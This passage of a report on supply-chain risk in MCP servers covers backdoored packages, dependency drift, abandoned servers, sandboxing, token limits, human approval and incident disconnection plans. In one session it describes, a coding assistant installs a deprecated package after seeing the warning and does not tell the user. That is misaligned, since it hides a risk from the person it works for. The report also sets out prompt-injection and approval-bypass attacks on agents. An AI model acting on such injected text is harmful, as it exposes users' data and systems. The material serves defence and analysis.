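| Searching a public malware database | A match | 26 September |

The last date comes from OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which appeared nine days after the backdoor. An ordinary malware scanner might not have caught it sooner, since Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that the package contained no disguised code and stole no passwords directly. Adding a recipient is also normal behaviour for an email program. Koi says its own product caught the change in behaviour automatically.

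Semgrep concludes that using the genuine server from GitHub would have been enough, and the dates support this. A developer could have found the problem in a minute or two by looking for the package on Postmark's website. Bishop Fox, a security-testing firm, instead warns that a package's clean history does not guarantee that later versions will be safe, and recommends pinning a reviewed version and reviewing again before each update. That would have protected a customer who installed the package on 16 September, but pinning would not have protected one who first installed it on the 18th without reading the code, because that version contained the backdoor.

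### What marketplaces accept

Postmark's customers could at least ask Postmark, but for many servers, developers rely on a marketplace listing. In 2026, three security vendors published measurements relevant to how well checks work in practice. Their findings are useful because there is little independent work on the subject, but all three sell products to companies that worry about the results, so their choice of what to measure deserves some caution.

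In April 2026, as part of a dispute with Anthropic over MCP's local transport, OX Security submitted a test entry to 11 marketplaces to see whether they review what they list. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine accepted the entry. The Russian magazine Xakep confirms that the entry contained no real malware and quotes the researchers as saying that some of the nine had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* names only GitHub's managed registry as having blocked the submission, so the outcome at the remaining marketplace is unclear.

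The test shows that an attacker could get a listing in most of these marketplaces. It did not measure how many hostile servers they carry or how quickly they remove one after a complaint. Reviewers, where a marketplace had them, might also have treated an entry with real malware differently. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* presents GitHub's result as proof that gating is possible. For customers, a listing should therefore count for nothing unless the marketplace says what it checks.

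### Why pinned servers still changed

Corelight found that pinning a server to a fixed release can still leave its dependencies free to change. Help Net Security reports that one server on Corelight's laboratory workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its configuration named a fixed release and nobody had touched it. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens, and MCP's development kit.

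The cause was how the assistant started the server. It used uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it from a single line of configuration. That line fixed the server's version but not the versions of its dependencies. For those, uvx followed the requirements declared in the server's package and skipped the project's lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency. uvx therefore selected dependency versions from PyPI again each time it rebuilt the environment. Most launches reused an environment stored on the machine, but for one server, which the assistant started 162 times in a week, the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

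A server can pick up a hijacked package each time it rebuilds. Suppose it rebuilds every 48 hours, at times unrelated to any attack. If a malicious version of one of its dependencies stays available for 12 hours, as in npm's November 2025 case, the chance that a rebuild falls in that window is 12/48, or 25%. For a window of 2.5 hours, it is about 5%. That may be tolerable for one attack, but the server runs the risk again every time somebody hijacks any of its 69 packages. Rebuilding also limits what the retailer's developers could achieve in their free day, because they might read every line of the database server and still not know which versions of its dependencies the next launch would install.

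Corelight also looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or image build. Fetching packages only at installation is less serious, because the server won't change between launches. The sample is small and was not random. James Lagermann, who led the work, says that every administrator he has talked to had at least one server with the problem, but he doesn't say how many he has talked to. Help Net Security mentions no malicious package among those that changed. The study does establish the mechanism, and a firm that uses such launchers can check its own machines for it.

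Corelight applied the remedy by freezing five servers. It fixed each one to a particular commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times in total over two weeks, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day.

### Agents that install abandoned servers

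AI agents increasingly choose which server to install. When a developer asks a coding assistant to set up access to GitHub, for example, the assistant has to supply a package name. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow Labs, the research arm of Glow Security, read transcripts of real coding sessions and found assistants installing servers that their makers had abandoned. In 98% of the sessions where an assistant installed or suggested an abandoned server, the name apparently came from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Glow looked only at such sessions, so these figures don't show how common the installations are.

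Glow found four serious flaws in a set of Anthropic's old reference servers. The worst lets a hostile web page or message run any command on the machine through a server meant to control a browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow knows of no attacks that use the flaws, but npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. Repeated downloads inflate that figure, as they do the download count for MCP itself. Even so, five of the packages are among npm's 100 most popular for MCP.

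npm's rules prevent owners from deleting widely used packages, even vulnerable ones. A package can be withdrawn only if it has one owner, had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week, and is not used by any other public package. The abandoned GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. npm adopted limits on removal after a developer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad in 2016 and broke software across the web. These limits protect software that depends on a package, but they also keep vulnerable packages in circulation. npm does remove malware, but Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen found no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable.

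The owner can mark a package as deprecated, which triggers a warning but does not block installation. In one session the assistant looked the package up, received the warning and installed the package anyway without telling the user. An inventory may also miss these servers. They start through npx, npm's counterpart to uvx, so they appear in no dependency file, and the machine's software list shows no new application. Even a scanner that found the package would have no entry to match, because the flaws are not in the public vulnerability catalogue.

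### Lock files, vendored copies and private registries

Defenders of checking can fairly reply that most of these failures happened because companies only partly implemented their checks. Corelight's servers drifted because the launcher ignored an existing lock file. A company can go further and *vendor* its dependencies, keeping copies of their code in its own repository so that a build never fetches anything from outside. Bishop Fox recommends this along with an internal registry from which staff install only servers the company has reviewed.

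A private registry also addresses much of what OX and Glow found. If developers' machines can download packages only from the company's registry, what a public marketplace accepts no longer matters. An assistant may still request an abandoned GitHub server, but the download will fail. This works better than instructing the assistant to be careful because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. For companies without a registry, Cohen suggests a lighter version that uses a check many assistants can run before each command to block deprecated packages.

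These measures need continuing work. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann's team checks its own servers for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning. A bank can do that, but the accountancy practice with twelve staff can't. If the practice freezes the calendar server and forgets it, it will avoid next month's hijacked release but remain exposed to every flaw researchers later find in the frozen version. Waiting periods have a similar drawback because they delay security fixes as well as attacks. A sensible rule lets urgent fixes through early once a person has reviewed them.

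A small firm could instead use a catalogue that somebody else maintains. Stacklok repackages a selected set of MCP servers as container images, and says that strictly pinning the third-party ones kept its users from pulling bad releases during the attack of September 2025. This is probably a good choice for such a firm, but it would have to trust Stacklok, whose catalogue would become another shared component. A private registry that automatically copies new releases from npm would not give this protection.

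### Remote servers change after the check

Lock files and private registries work on files, but a remote server gives the customer none. Even if its operator publishes source code, the running program can differ entirely from the public repository, as The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) points out. The article comes from OX Security, which in October 2026 published a survey of 15,465 servers from five public registries. Removing duplicates left 5,095 distinct hostnames, the network names used to reach servers.

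The survey found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to customers with rules about where their data may go, though a European firm may prefer a server in Frankfurt. Another 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, ran through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that somebody was serving the public from a personal computer, and 2.3% no longer led anywhere. These figures don't show whether a server does what it claims to do. The survey also leaves out privately run servers, because it covers only public listings, and it counts hostnames rather than users, so a hostname that no longer works may have had no users.

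Only six of the dead hostnames had expired domains, but they show that an approval can remain in force after the original server is gone. Anyone could register these domains for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. An approved list that identifies servers by hostname would let those requests through, and the new owner could obtain a valid encryption certificate for the domain through the usual process.

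An attacker may not need to wait for a domain to lapse. tianpan.co's *MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a flaw in Smithery, a registry that also hosts servers. The flaw exposed tokens that controlled more than 3,000 of those servers. An outsider with one of these tokens could have changed a server even if its operator was honest and its customers had checked it carefully.

Customers of remote servers can repeat some checks, such as comparing tool descriptions at every connection and watching for changes in a domain's ownership. They can also require the operator by contract to announce new versions. None of these measures reveals a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

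## The case for limiting what a trusted component can do

A customer can't see what a remote server does with its data, but it can decide which data and credentials the server receives. People who favour limits argue that some component will fail after passing every check, so the customer should decide beforehand how much damage that failure can do. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, says in VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* that firms should treat MCP's local transport "like production shell access", meaning the ability to run any command on a live machine. He would deny everything by default and then permit only what each server needs.

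A limit can work even if nobody notices the attack. For example, a stolen token that doesn't grant access to a mailbox can't be used to open it, however the thief got the token. But something outside the attacker's control must enforce the limit. Instructing the model never to reveal customer records isn't enough, because an attacker who can steer the model may be able to make it ignore the instruction.

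### Sandboxes and lists of outgoing addresses

A sandbox confines a program to the files and network connections that the operating system or a container allows it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not supply one, and its security policy leaves enforcing isolation to anyone who wants local servers to run with fewer rights. If each server has its own sandbox, hostile code in the retailer's database server can't read the email server's settings or the developers' other files. It can still use the database password, falsify query results and feed text to the model, because the server needs access to the password, the results and the model to do its job.

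A sandbox should also restrict incoming connections. In June 2025, Backslash Security analyzed 7,000 MCP servers and found hundreds that anyone on the same local network could reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

A firewall outside the sandbox can restrict outgoing traffic to a list of permitted addresses. The database server needs to reach the database and probably nothing else. With such a list, hostile code cannot send records straight to the attacker's machine, and an attacker cannot use a request-forgery flaw to reach internal systems that are off the list. Hostile code can still use the permitted addresses. The list would not have stopped the postmark-mcp backdoor, because the server had to reach the mail service to work and the stolen copies left as ordinary email. A launcher that downloads packages at every start also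 weakens the list, since the firm must then permit a public registry to which anybody can upload. It is better to install the server first, then block access to the registry before running it.

Neither control works on a remote server, where the retailer can limit only what it sends and which credentials it hands over.

### What a thief can do with an email token

Suppose the retailer's support mailbox holds 50,000 messages and receives 200 more each day. The email server sends about 40 refund notices a day, and the mail service allows any account to send 100 messages in any 60 minutes. A thief gets in, and the retailer notices ten days later. The damage depends on the token and on whether the thief copied it or still controls the server.

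| | Permanent full-mailbox token | 15-minute send-only token, copied once | 15-minute send-only token, thief controls the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and incoming messages the thief can read | 52,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund notices the thief can read | 400, in the sent folder | 0 | 400, as they pass through |
| Messages the thief can send as the retailer | 24,000 | At most 100 | 24,000 |
| Messages the thief can delete | All | 0 | 0 |
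| Other accounts the thief can enter by requesting a password reset | Any that use this address and need no second check | None | None |

The password resets may matter most, because an attacker with a full-mailbox token can use them to get into accounts that have no connection with MCP. A firm that lists only what the email server does would miss those accounts.

Both restrictions reduce the blast radius. The narrow scope removes nodes from it by keeping the mailbox out of reach in both send-only cases. The short token life reduces the days of exposure, but only when a thief has copied the token, because a thief who controls the server receives a new one every 15 minutes. A daily cap of 60 messages, above the normal 40, would reduce the 24,000 messages to 600.

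The retailer should also keep the credential that renews the token in a separate program, which passes the email server only the short-lived token. If the credential is in the server's settings, the thief can copy it and obtain new tokens indefinitely.

Even this arrangement would not have stopped the postmark-mcp backdoor, which needed only permission to send email. The mail service could have blocked the hidden copy with a rule that limits each refund notice to one recipient, whose address must come from the order records.

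Limits on access tokens also work only if the server requires a token. A Fudan University study from May 2026, which Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* summarises, found that 3,233 of 7,973 reachable remote servers (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. The researchers looked more closely at 119 servers with OAuth logins and found at least one flaw in each.

### Separate identities and read-only access

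If two agents share one account, the retailer can't tell from the logs which of them read a record, and it can't revoke access for one without stopping the other. Giving each agent its own identity solves both problems and lets the retailer limit each agent to the rights its job needs. Separate identities don't stop a steered agent from passing a harmful request to another agent, which then acts on it under its own valid identity.

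Read-only access prevents a compromised component from changing or deleting data. The retailer's support agent needs to look up orders, so its database account can be limited to reading the order and customer tables. The database must enforce this limit, because the tool's read-only annotation is untrusted. An attacker with read-only access can still copy every record in those tables, so the retailer might also limit each query to one customer's records.

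### Approval and separate sessions

Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to an outsider. The host should show the recipient and amount from the tool call, because the model's summary may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Approval can then catch a harmful request that came from text in a document or tool description, but not what a server does after the person approves the call. In the postmark-mcp case, the approver would have seen the right recipient, and the server would have added the hidden one afterwards.

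The remaining limit is on what an agent can combine in one session. An agent can leak data if it has access to private records, text from strangers and a way to send messages out, because a stranger can write instructions that lead the model to send the records. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. But the retailer's support agent has all three by design, since it reads a stranger's complaint, looks up her order and emails her.

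The retailer could split the job between two sessions. The first reads the complaint, has no access to records or email, and returns only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. An ordinary program checks that the order belongs to the sender. The second session, which never receives the complaint, looks up the order and fills in a template. Hostile text can still make the first session choose the wrong reason, perhaps leading to an undeserved refund, but it can't carry instructions into the session that has access to the records. If a developer later adds a free-text "notes" field between the sessions, it could carry those instructions again. Splitting sessions also doesn't protect against malicious code in the database server, which can do harm without influencing the model.

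### How much existing defences cover

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, compared 49 attacks with 13 defence tools built for MCP. They assigned each attack to the first part of the system that can stop it, such as the model, the host or the network connection, and named a fallback in case that defence fails. Most of the limits described here are fallbacks. They classified four tools as ones that isolate components, and noted that such tools are designed for a partial compromise and reduce its consequences without recognising malicious intent.

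In their summary, ten of the 13 tools cover none of the attacks on the network connection, and the best, Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, covers half. No tool covers more than 38% of the attacks assigned to the host, which decides whether to carry out the model's requests. In their detailed grid, no tool covers poisoned messages between agents, the route that led to the ledger at the accountancy practice.

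The percentages are rough. "Covered" means a tool is in a position to detect, block or constrain an attack, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not measure whether it succeeds. The network category contains only four attacks, so covering half of them means covering two. The figures also conflict, because Stacklok's ToolHive covers every attack on registries and the supply chain according to the summary but none according to the grid, and the abstract lists the supply chain among the persistent gaps. The survey includes only tools made for MCP, so it leaves out the firewalls, encrypted connections and operating-system sandboxes that a firm may already have. Its finding that few products protect the host is more useful than any particular number.

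It is harder to establish whether limits work in practice because, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues observe, most benchmarks test attacks and seldom connect them with the available defences. Hao and Tan, however, compared ordinary and hardened versions of their email, document and cryptocurrency servers. Hardening raised the score for how many risky features had a safeguard from 0.173 to 0.697 and cut the residual-risk score by about 60%, from 15.31 to 6.09. In one test, the ordinary server sent data to an address hidden in an image, while the hardened server blocked the attempt.

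These scores describe how the servers are built, so a 60% lower score does not mean 60% fewer successful attacks. Hao and Tan also report that servers can keep the same functions after hardening. That is a good sign for their usefulness, but a tool can remain available and still reject a legitimate request.

A more decisive test would run the same agent with and without a limit, on ordinary and hostile tasks, and report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary jobs get done. If a limit cut successful attacks from 32 to 4 in 100 but also cut finished jobs from 90 to 70 in 100, a bank might accept it, but a busy support desk might not. The test should also record what each successful attack obtained. A send-only token may reduce the loss from a whole mailbox to a few messages without changing the success rate, and a benchmark that counts only successful attacks would not measure that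 benefit.

### Who should limit MCP's local transport

MCP's development kits let an application start a local server by naming a command and its arguments. If the application lets a stranger fill in those fields, for instance through a web settings page, the stranger can run any command on the machine. The command runs even if no MCP server starts, and the error message appears only afterwards. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* recounts how OX Security's researchers found this behavior in GPT Researcher, a research assistant, and traced it through an adapter from the software company LangChain to Anthropic's own kits. The researchers contacted Anthropic in January 2026 and published in April, after more than 30 disclosures to affected projects.

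OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that the kits run only commands declared in a manifest or on an approved list. OX says this one change would instantly protect every project built on them. OX's technical account adds a milder option, in which developers who want to allow arbitrary commands must set a flag that marks this as unsafe.

Anthropic calls the behaviour expected. In a statement to OX quoted by ITPro, it denied that the behaviour was a valid vulnerability, saying that it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also said that the transport is secure by default and that developers must check their own inputs. As VentureBeat explains the reasoning, the transport exists to launch programs, and anyone who can edit its configuration already has authority to run them. A restriction would either break that function or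 move the problem into whatever program the transport launched. According to bdtechtalks, LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behaviour was by design.

OX's figures have travelled widely, often without the distinctions between them.

| Figure | What kind of figure it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million downloads | A download total | How many people use the software, and how many let outsiders set the command |
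| About 7,000 public servers | A count from a scan of public addresses | Whether each would accept a stranger's command |
| Up to 200,000 instances | An extrapolation from that scan | Whether the rest resemble the scanned ones |
| Six production platforms | Systems on which OX ran commands | How typical they are |

VentureBeat explains the 7,000 and 200,000 figures, but its closing paragraph contradicts that explanation by describing the 200,000 servers as documented. OX's figures are also inconsistent. The summary on the page for its cheat sheet, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, gives 50 million downloads and changes "up to 200,000" to "200K+". The strongest evidence is OX's demonstration that the attack worked on six platforms with paying customers.

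Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own company's MCP server after the advisory, argues that the finding is narrower than its headline because the flaw also depends on a mistake that lets untrusted input reach the launch settings in an MCP client. If only a firm's administrators can edit those settings, attackers can't use this route. VentureBeat therefore overstates the risk by telling every firm with a local MCP server that it is exposed.

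Many projects made the mistake. The table combines the status in OX's advisory with VentureBeat's check of 1 May 2026. Some projects may have issued fixes since then.

| Project | How OX reached the command setting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, Bisheng | As a logged-in user | Patched |
| DocsGPT | By changing the connection type in a request | Patched |
| LangFlow | Without a login | Partly fixed |
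| Flowise, Upsonic | By getting around a list of permitted commands | Flowise hardened but bypassed; Upsonic issued a warning |
| Windsurf | Through planted text, with no approval from the user | Reported, fix unconfirmed |
| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Through the web interface, mostly without a login | Reported, fix unconfirmed |

Flowise is a tool for building AI applications. Its developers knew of the risk and permitted only certain commands, but one of those commands could be used to run others. This supports OX's argument that thousands of developers will not each get this right. It also supports Anthropic's argument that restricting the command only moves the problem, and it suggests that a simple list of permitted commands in the official kits might fail in the same way.

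OX's milder option, a flag, looks worthwhile for both copycat projects and careful ones. It would take little work to add, break nothing for developers who set it, and make risky code easy to find.

However, projects would get no protection until they adopted the new kit, and some would set the flag without adding any checks of their own.

Neither proposal would restrain a malicious server that a user chose to install, because the server's command would be on the list. A firm therefore needs the sandbox whichever side is right, and OX also recommends one.

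Anthropic has not changed the transport. It added a warning to its security guidance nine days after OX first made contact, and in late September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that individual projects still had to patch themselves. The maintainers have left the subject open. Model Context Protocol lists process isolation for local servers within the scope of its Security Interest Group, which reviews threats and passes proposals on. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) prioritizes agent identity and the hardening of HTTP connections, but the HTTP work concerns remote servers.

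The July 2026 MCP specification gives customers more to enforce. Nik Kale, who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the specification shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. The network company Akamai makes a similar point in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), and warns that a request whose headers and body don't match can get past security controls. A firm that blocks tools by reading the header should check that the body names the same tool.

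### Approval fatigue, lost usefulness and drift

People who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 200 emails and refunds a day and a member of staff spends ten seconds on each. The reviews take 33 minutes a day, and if one request in 10,000 is hostile, the reviewer sees one about every 50 days. Most people would look for a way to stop the prompts, and software often provides one. In a test that Infosecurity Magazine reports, OX gave a malicious server "always-allow" permission for a harmless file in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The server then requested a type of file that stores passwords and received it without another prompt. According to OX, Anthropic replied that always-allow is documented to work this way and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary.

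Defenders of human approval reply that a firm should require it rarely. The retailer could let a program approve refunds below $50 to the card that paid for the order, and send a person only the rest, perhaps eight a day. An attacker might then request many small refunds, so the program also needs a daily limit above which it stops and alerts someone. This seems sound for payments, where amounts and destinations are easy to check. It works less well for a coding assistant, whose next command may be harmless or disastrous depending on details that a tired developer will miss. VentureBeat adds that several coding tools ask users to approve a configuration change without showing that it will run a command, so greater alertness would not help.

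A second complaint is that limits stop agents from freely combining tools, which is what makes them useful. This complaint is weak for the email server, which never needed to read the mailbox, but stronger against separate sessions. If a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and that the replacement went to her late mother's address, her problem won't fit a fixed list of reasons, and the retailer must pass her to a person. An office assistant is even harder to limit, because it may have to book a flight in the morning and search contracts in the afternoon, and nobody can say in advance what it will need. Limits suit agents with narrow jobs, which is a reason to build several narrow agents where the work allows it.

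Limits also tend to loosen over time. Somebody widens a token's permissions to finish an urgent job and forgets to narrow them again, and MCP clients add to the problem by requesting their old scopes along with each new one. Expiry dates on all extra permissions help, as does a monthly comparison of the rights each component holds with those it has used. The firm should also check that the limits are enforced by attempting what they forbid. For example, an engineer can try to open the mailbox with the email server's token, or try to reach an unlisted address from inside the database server's sandbox.

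## The case for planning disconnection in advance

Comparing the access a component has with the access it uses can help remove the excess, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to disconnect the component in an emergency. People who favour planning the disconnection in advance expect to need that knowledge, because hijacked packages pass checks and even a confined server holds the password it needs for its job. Once somebody notices a compromise, any further damage depends on how fast the organisation can find and cut every link to the component.

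Working out how to disconnect a component during an incident is slow. Suppose the retailer learns on a Saturday night that its email server is malicious. Staff have to find out which machines and settings connect to the server, which tokens it held, and who can revoke them at the mail service. They also have to decide whether the shop can stop sending refund notices until Monday. If one developer knows most of the answers and she is on a plane, the server keeps its access until she lands. The answers don't depend on the incident, so she could have written them down beforehand in an afternoon.

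### Two disconnections by government order

CISA, the agency that oversees cybersecurity for US civilian departments, has ordered emergency disconnections of ordinary software. Two of its orders show how much work follows a disconnection.

Attackers had hidden a backdoor in some versions of SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring program. In *ED 21-01*, issued on Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down a range of Orion versions immediately. Senior officials had until noon the next day to confirm that their agencies had done so. CISA knew of no other remedy at the time.

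Disconnecting quickly can destroy evidence, because switching a machine off erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. The order therefore required agencies with trained staff and the right tools to copy the memory or disks first, and the others to disconnect immediately. Agencies then had to remove the attackers' accounts and any other footholds before rebuilding the machines that Orion monitored and resetting every credential it had used or stored. The sequence makes sense because an intruder who still has an account may be able to steal the new passwords too.

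Agencies had less than a day to disconnect Orion, but the rest of the response took months. On 18 December CISA narrowed the list of affected versions to five that contained the backdoor, so any agency running another version had disconnected a copy without it. In January 2021 CISA set conditions for using Orion again, and warned that even the repaired version carried some risk because the attackers had probably learned its code. CISA also had evidence that they had used other routes into networks, unrelated to Orion. It publicly released detailed guidance on evicting them on 14 May, five months after the first order (*Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, CISA, 2021).

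The other order covered Ivanti Connect Secure, which gives staff remote access to an internal network, and a related product. CISA had issued a directive with milder measures on 19 January 2024, but attackers found ways around earlier mitigations. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to disconnect every instance by the end of 2 February. *CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect Ivanti VPN instances by February 2* (Paganini, 2024) describes this as a 48-hour deadline. *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (Government Executive, 2024) reports that about 15 agencies were known to use the products.

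Agencies had two days to disconnect the devices. To reconnect one, an agency had to export its settings, reset it to its factory state, install a supported version, and load the settings again. It also had to replace any exposed certificates, keys and passwords. CISA told agencies to assume that the associated user accounts were compromised, so they had a month, until 1 March, to reset some passwords twice and revoke cloud tokens. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* (2024) also required agencies that had reconnected quickly to install another urgent fix by 12 February.

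Both orders support planning in advance because they gave agencies a sequence, deadlines and conditions for reconnecting, which a retailer without a plan would have to work out overnight. The orders also depended on agencies knowing where the products ran. During the SolarWinds response, CISA made each agency responsible for listing its systems hosted on other companies' machines. These precedents fit a local MCP server better than a vendor's model. An agency could unplug its own Ivanti device, but the retailer can close only its side of the connection to a hosted model and must rely on the vendor for the rest.

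### What current guidance asks for

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project at the standards body OASIS, tells organisations to keep an inventory of models, prompts and dependencies. It also tells them to be ready to disable an agent's tools, revoke leaked keys and return to an earlier version. The framework assigns roles for taking a model offline, a decision teams are likely to argue about during an incident. An incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers are consulted.

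Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, stolen cloud credentials, and attacks on an agent's memory or document store, but none covers a compromised vendor or tool server. Some of the general advice, such as copying a model's weights for investigators, works only if the organisation holds the model, and the retailer does not.

The Coalition for Secure AI builds on the incident guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in April 2025. The guidance covers incidents of every kind, and in it NIST asks organisations to include important suppliers in their planning, response and recovery. NIST leaves detailed procedures to other publications.

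The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is stricter about leaving a supplier. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and covers moving its data. The contract must also provide for a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. These requirements work well when a supplier closes or its quality declines. But if attackers control the supplier, the firm may have to disconnect the same day, too soon for a six-month migration plan to help.

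SANS, a security training organisation, published nine readiness questions after an AI agent attacked a company in July 2026. SANS asks how long the team would need to rotate every credential, and when it last actually did so. It also asks whether the plan covers a breach that starts with a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. In another question, it asks whether the team could switch to a model it controls if its provider refused to process evidence during an incident. The questions are useful because a team can time the answers, although SANS also uses them to recommend its courses.

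The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, gives more direct instructions. It tells companies that suspect a supply-chain compromise to disable the plugin, tool or integration immediately, rotate the keys that component could have accessed, and watch for misuse. It also says containment should be reversible.

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for agents, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations, where possible, to run agents separately from the services that supply their models. That should also make it easier to cut off either one without stopping the other.

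| Guidance | Does it name AI suppliers? | Could a team follow it to disconnect one? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Yes, including model developers and API hosts | In part, for tools and keys |
| NIST | No, it treats suppliers generally | No |
| DORA | No, it covers technology suppliers generally | No, each firm must write its own steps |
| SANS | Yes, model providers | No, it tests readiness |
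| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | It names AI plugins, tools and platforms | Yes, for the first hour |
| NCSC | It concentrates on agents | In part, for stopping an agent |

An organisation could combine these into a decent plan, but it would still have to supply the names, places and commands itself.

### What disconnection achieved in the Salesloft Drift theft

Critics object that cutting a connection doesn't end a compromise, because the attacker may already have the data or another way in. The August 2025 theft from Drift customers is a good test of this objection. Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connect to services such as Salesforce, where many keep customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, therefore held OAuth tokens for customers' accounts on those services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected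 organisations.

Notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center* trace the theft to the company's GitHub account. Between March and June 2025, an attacker downloaded code from that account and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), dates the theft of data from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August.

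TechTarget's *News brief* dates the first public notice to 20 August. In it, Salesloft said it had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce, asked customers to log in and reconnect, and told those who didn't use Salesforce that they were not affected. For the next eight days, a company that used Drift only with email had reason to think it was safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

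| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Drift's links to other services |
| 23 August | Workday, a customer | Its own Drift connection and tokens | Possible exposure through vendors that used Drift |
| 28 August | Google | Drift's email tokens and its link to Google Workspace | API keys and links to other services |
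| By 31 August | Salesforce | Drift's links to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot, then all of Salesloft's links to Salesforce | API keys for other services |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | All affected OAuth tokens, then Drift itself | API keys that customers managed |

The API keys remained because Salesloft could not revoke them. Each customer had to do that at the service that issued the key.

These events support much of the objection. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials. Cloudflare, another customer, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them, but replaced them all.

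Asking customers to reconnect was also risky. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for Salesloft and dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. By those dates, a customer who followed the first notice gave Drift a new token while the intrusion was still under way. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports that the attacker stole the replacement tokens. Still, a plan should specify what the supplier must establish before anyone reconnects, as CISA's orders did.

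A good plan can cover all of this. Google, for example, advised customers to review every service connected to Drift, replace the credentials, and search the exposed records for secrets. Timing is a harder objection for supporters of planning to answer. The known theft from Salesforce ended two days before the first notice, so a customer who waited for the notice could not have prevented it, however well prepared. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August, five days after the known theft ended. It then disconnected Drift and began checking which of its vendors used the product.

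If a customer had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's network addresses, that would probably have blocked the thief. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Google linked to the attack, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

The accountancy practice's figures support the same conclusion. Revoking the token as soon as the practice noticed the hostile server would have cut the blast radius by about a fifth, while the narrower token would have cut it by three-quarters.

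Planning can do more if it lets a firm act earlier. A firm that can disconnect a component and restore it within an hour can act on a suspicion and restore the component if the suspicion is wrong, while a firm that needs two days to disconnect it and a week to restore it will wait for proof. A customer who saw Drift's token in use from a Tor address on 9 August could have cut the connection that day, without waiting for Salesloft.

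A customer also needs a plan for when somebody else disconnects a component it uses. Salesforce cut off Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution, although Salesloft said there was no evidence of malicious activity in that product. Users could still make calls and import contacts from files, but they worked with old customer records and lost access to sales forecasts. When the connection returned, Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile its Salesloft and Salesforce records before synchronising them again.

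### Servers that return after the clean-up

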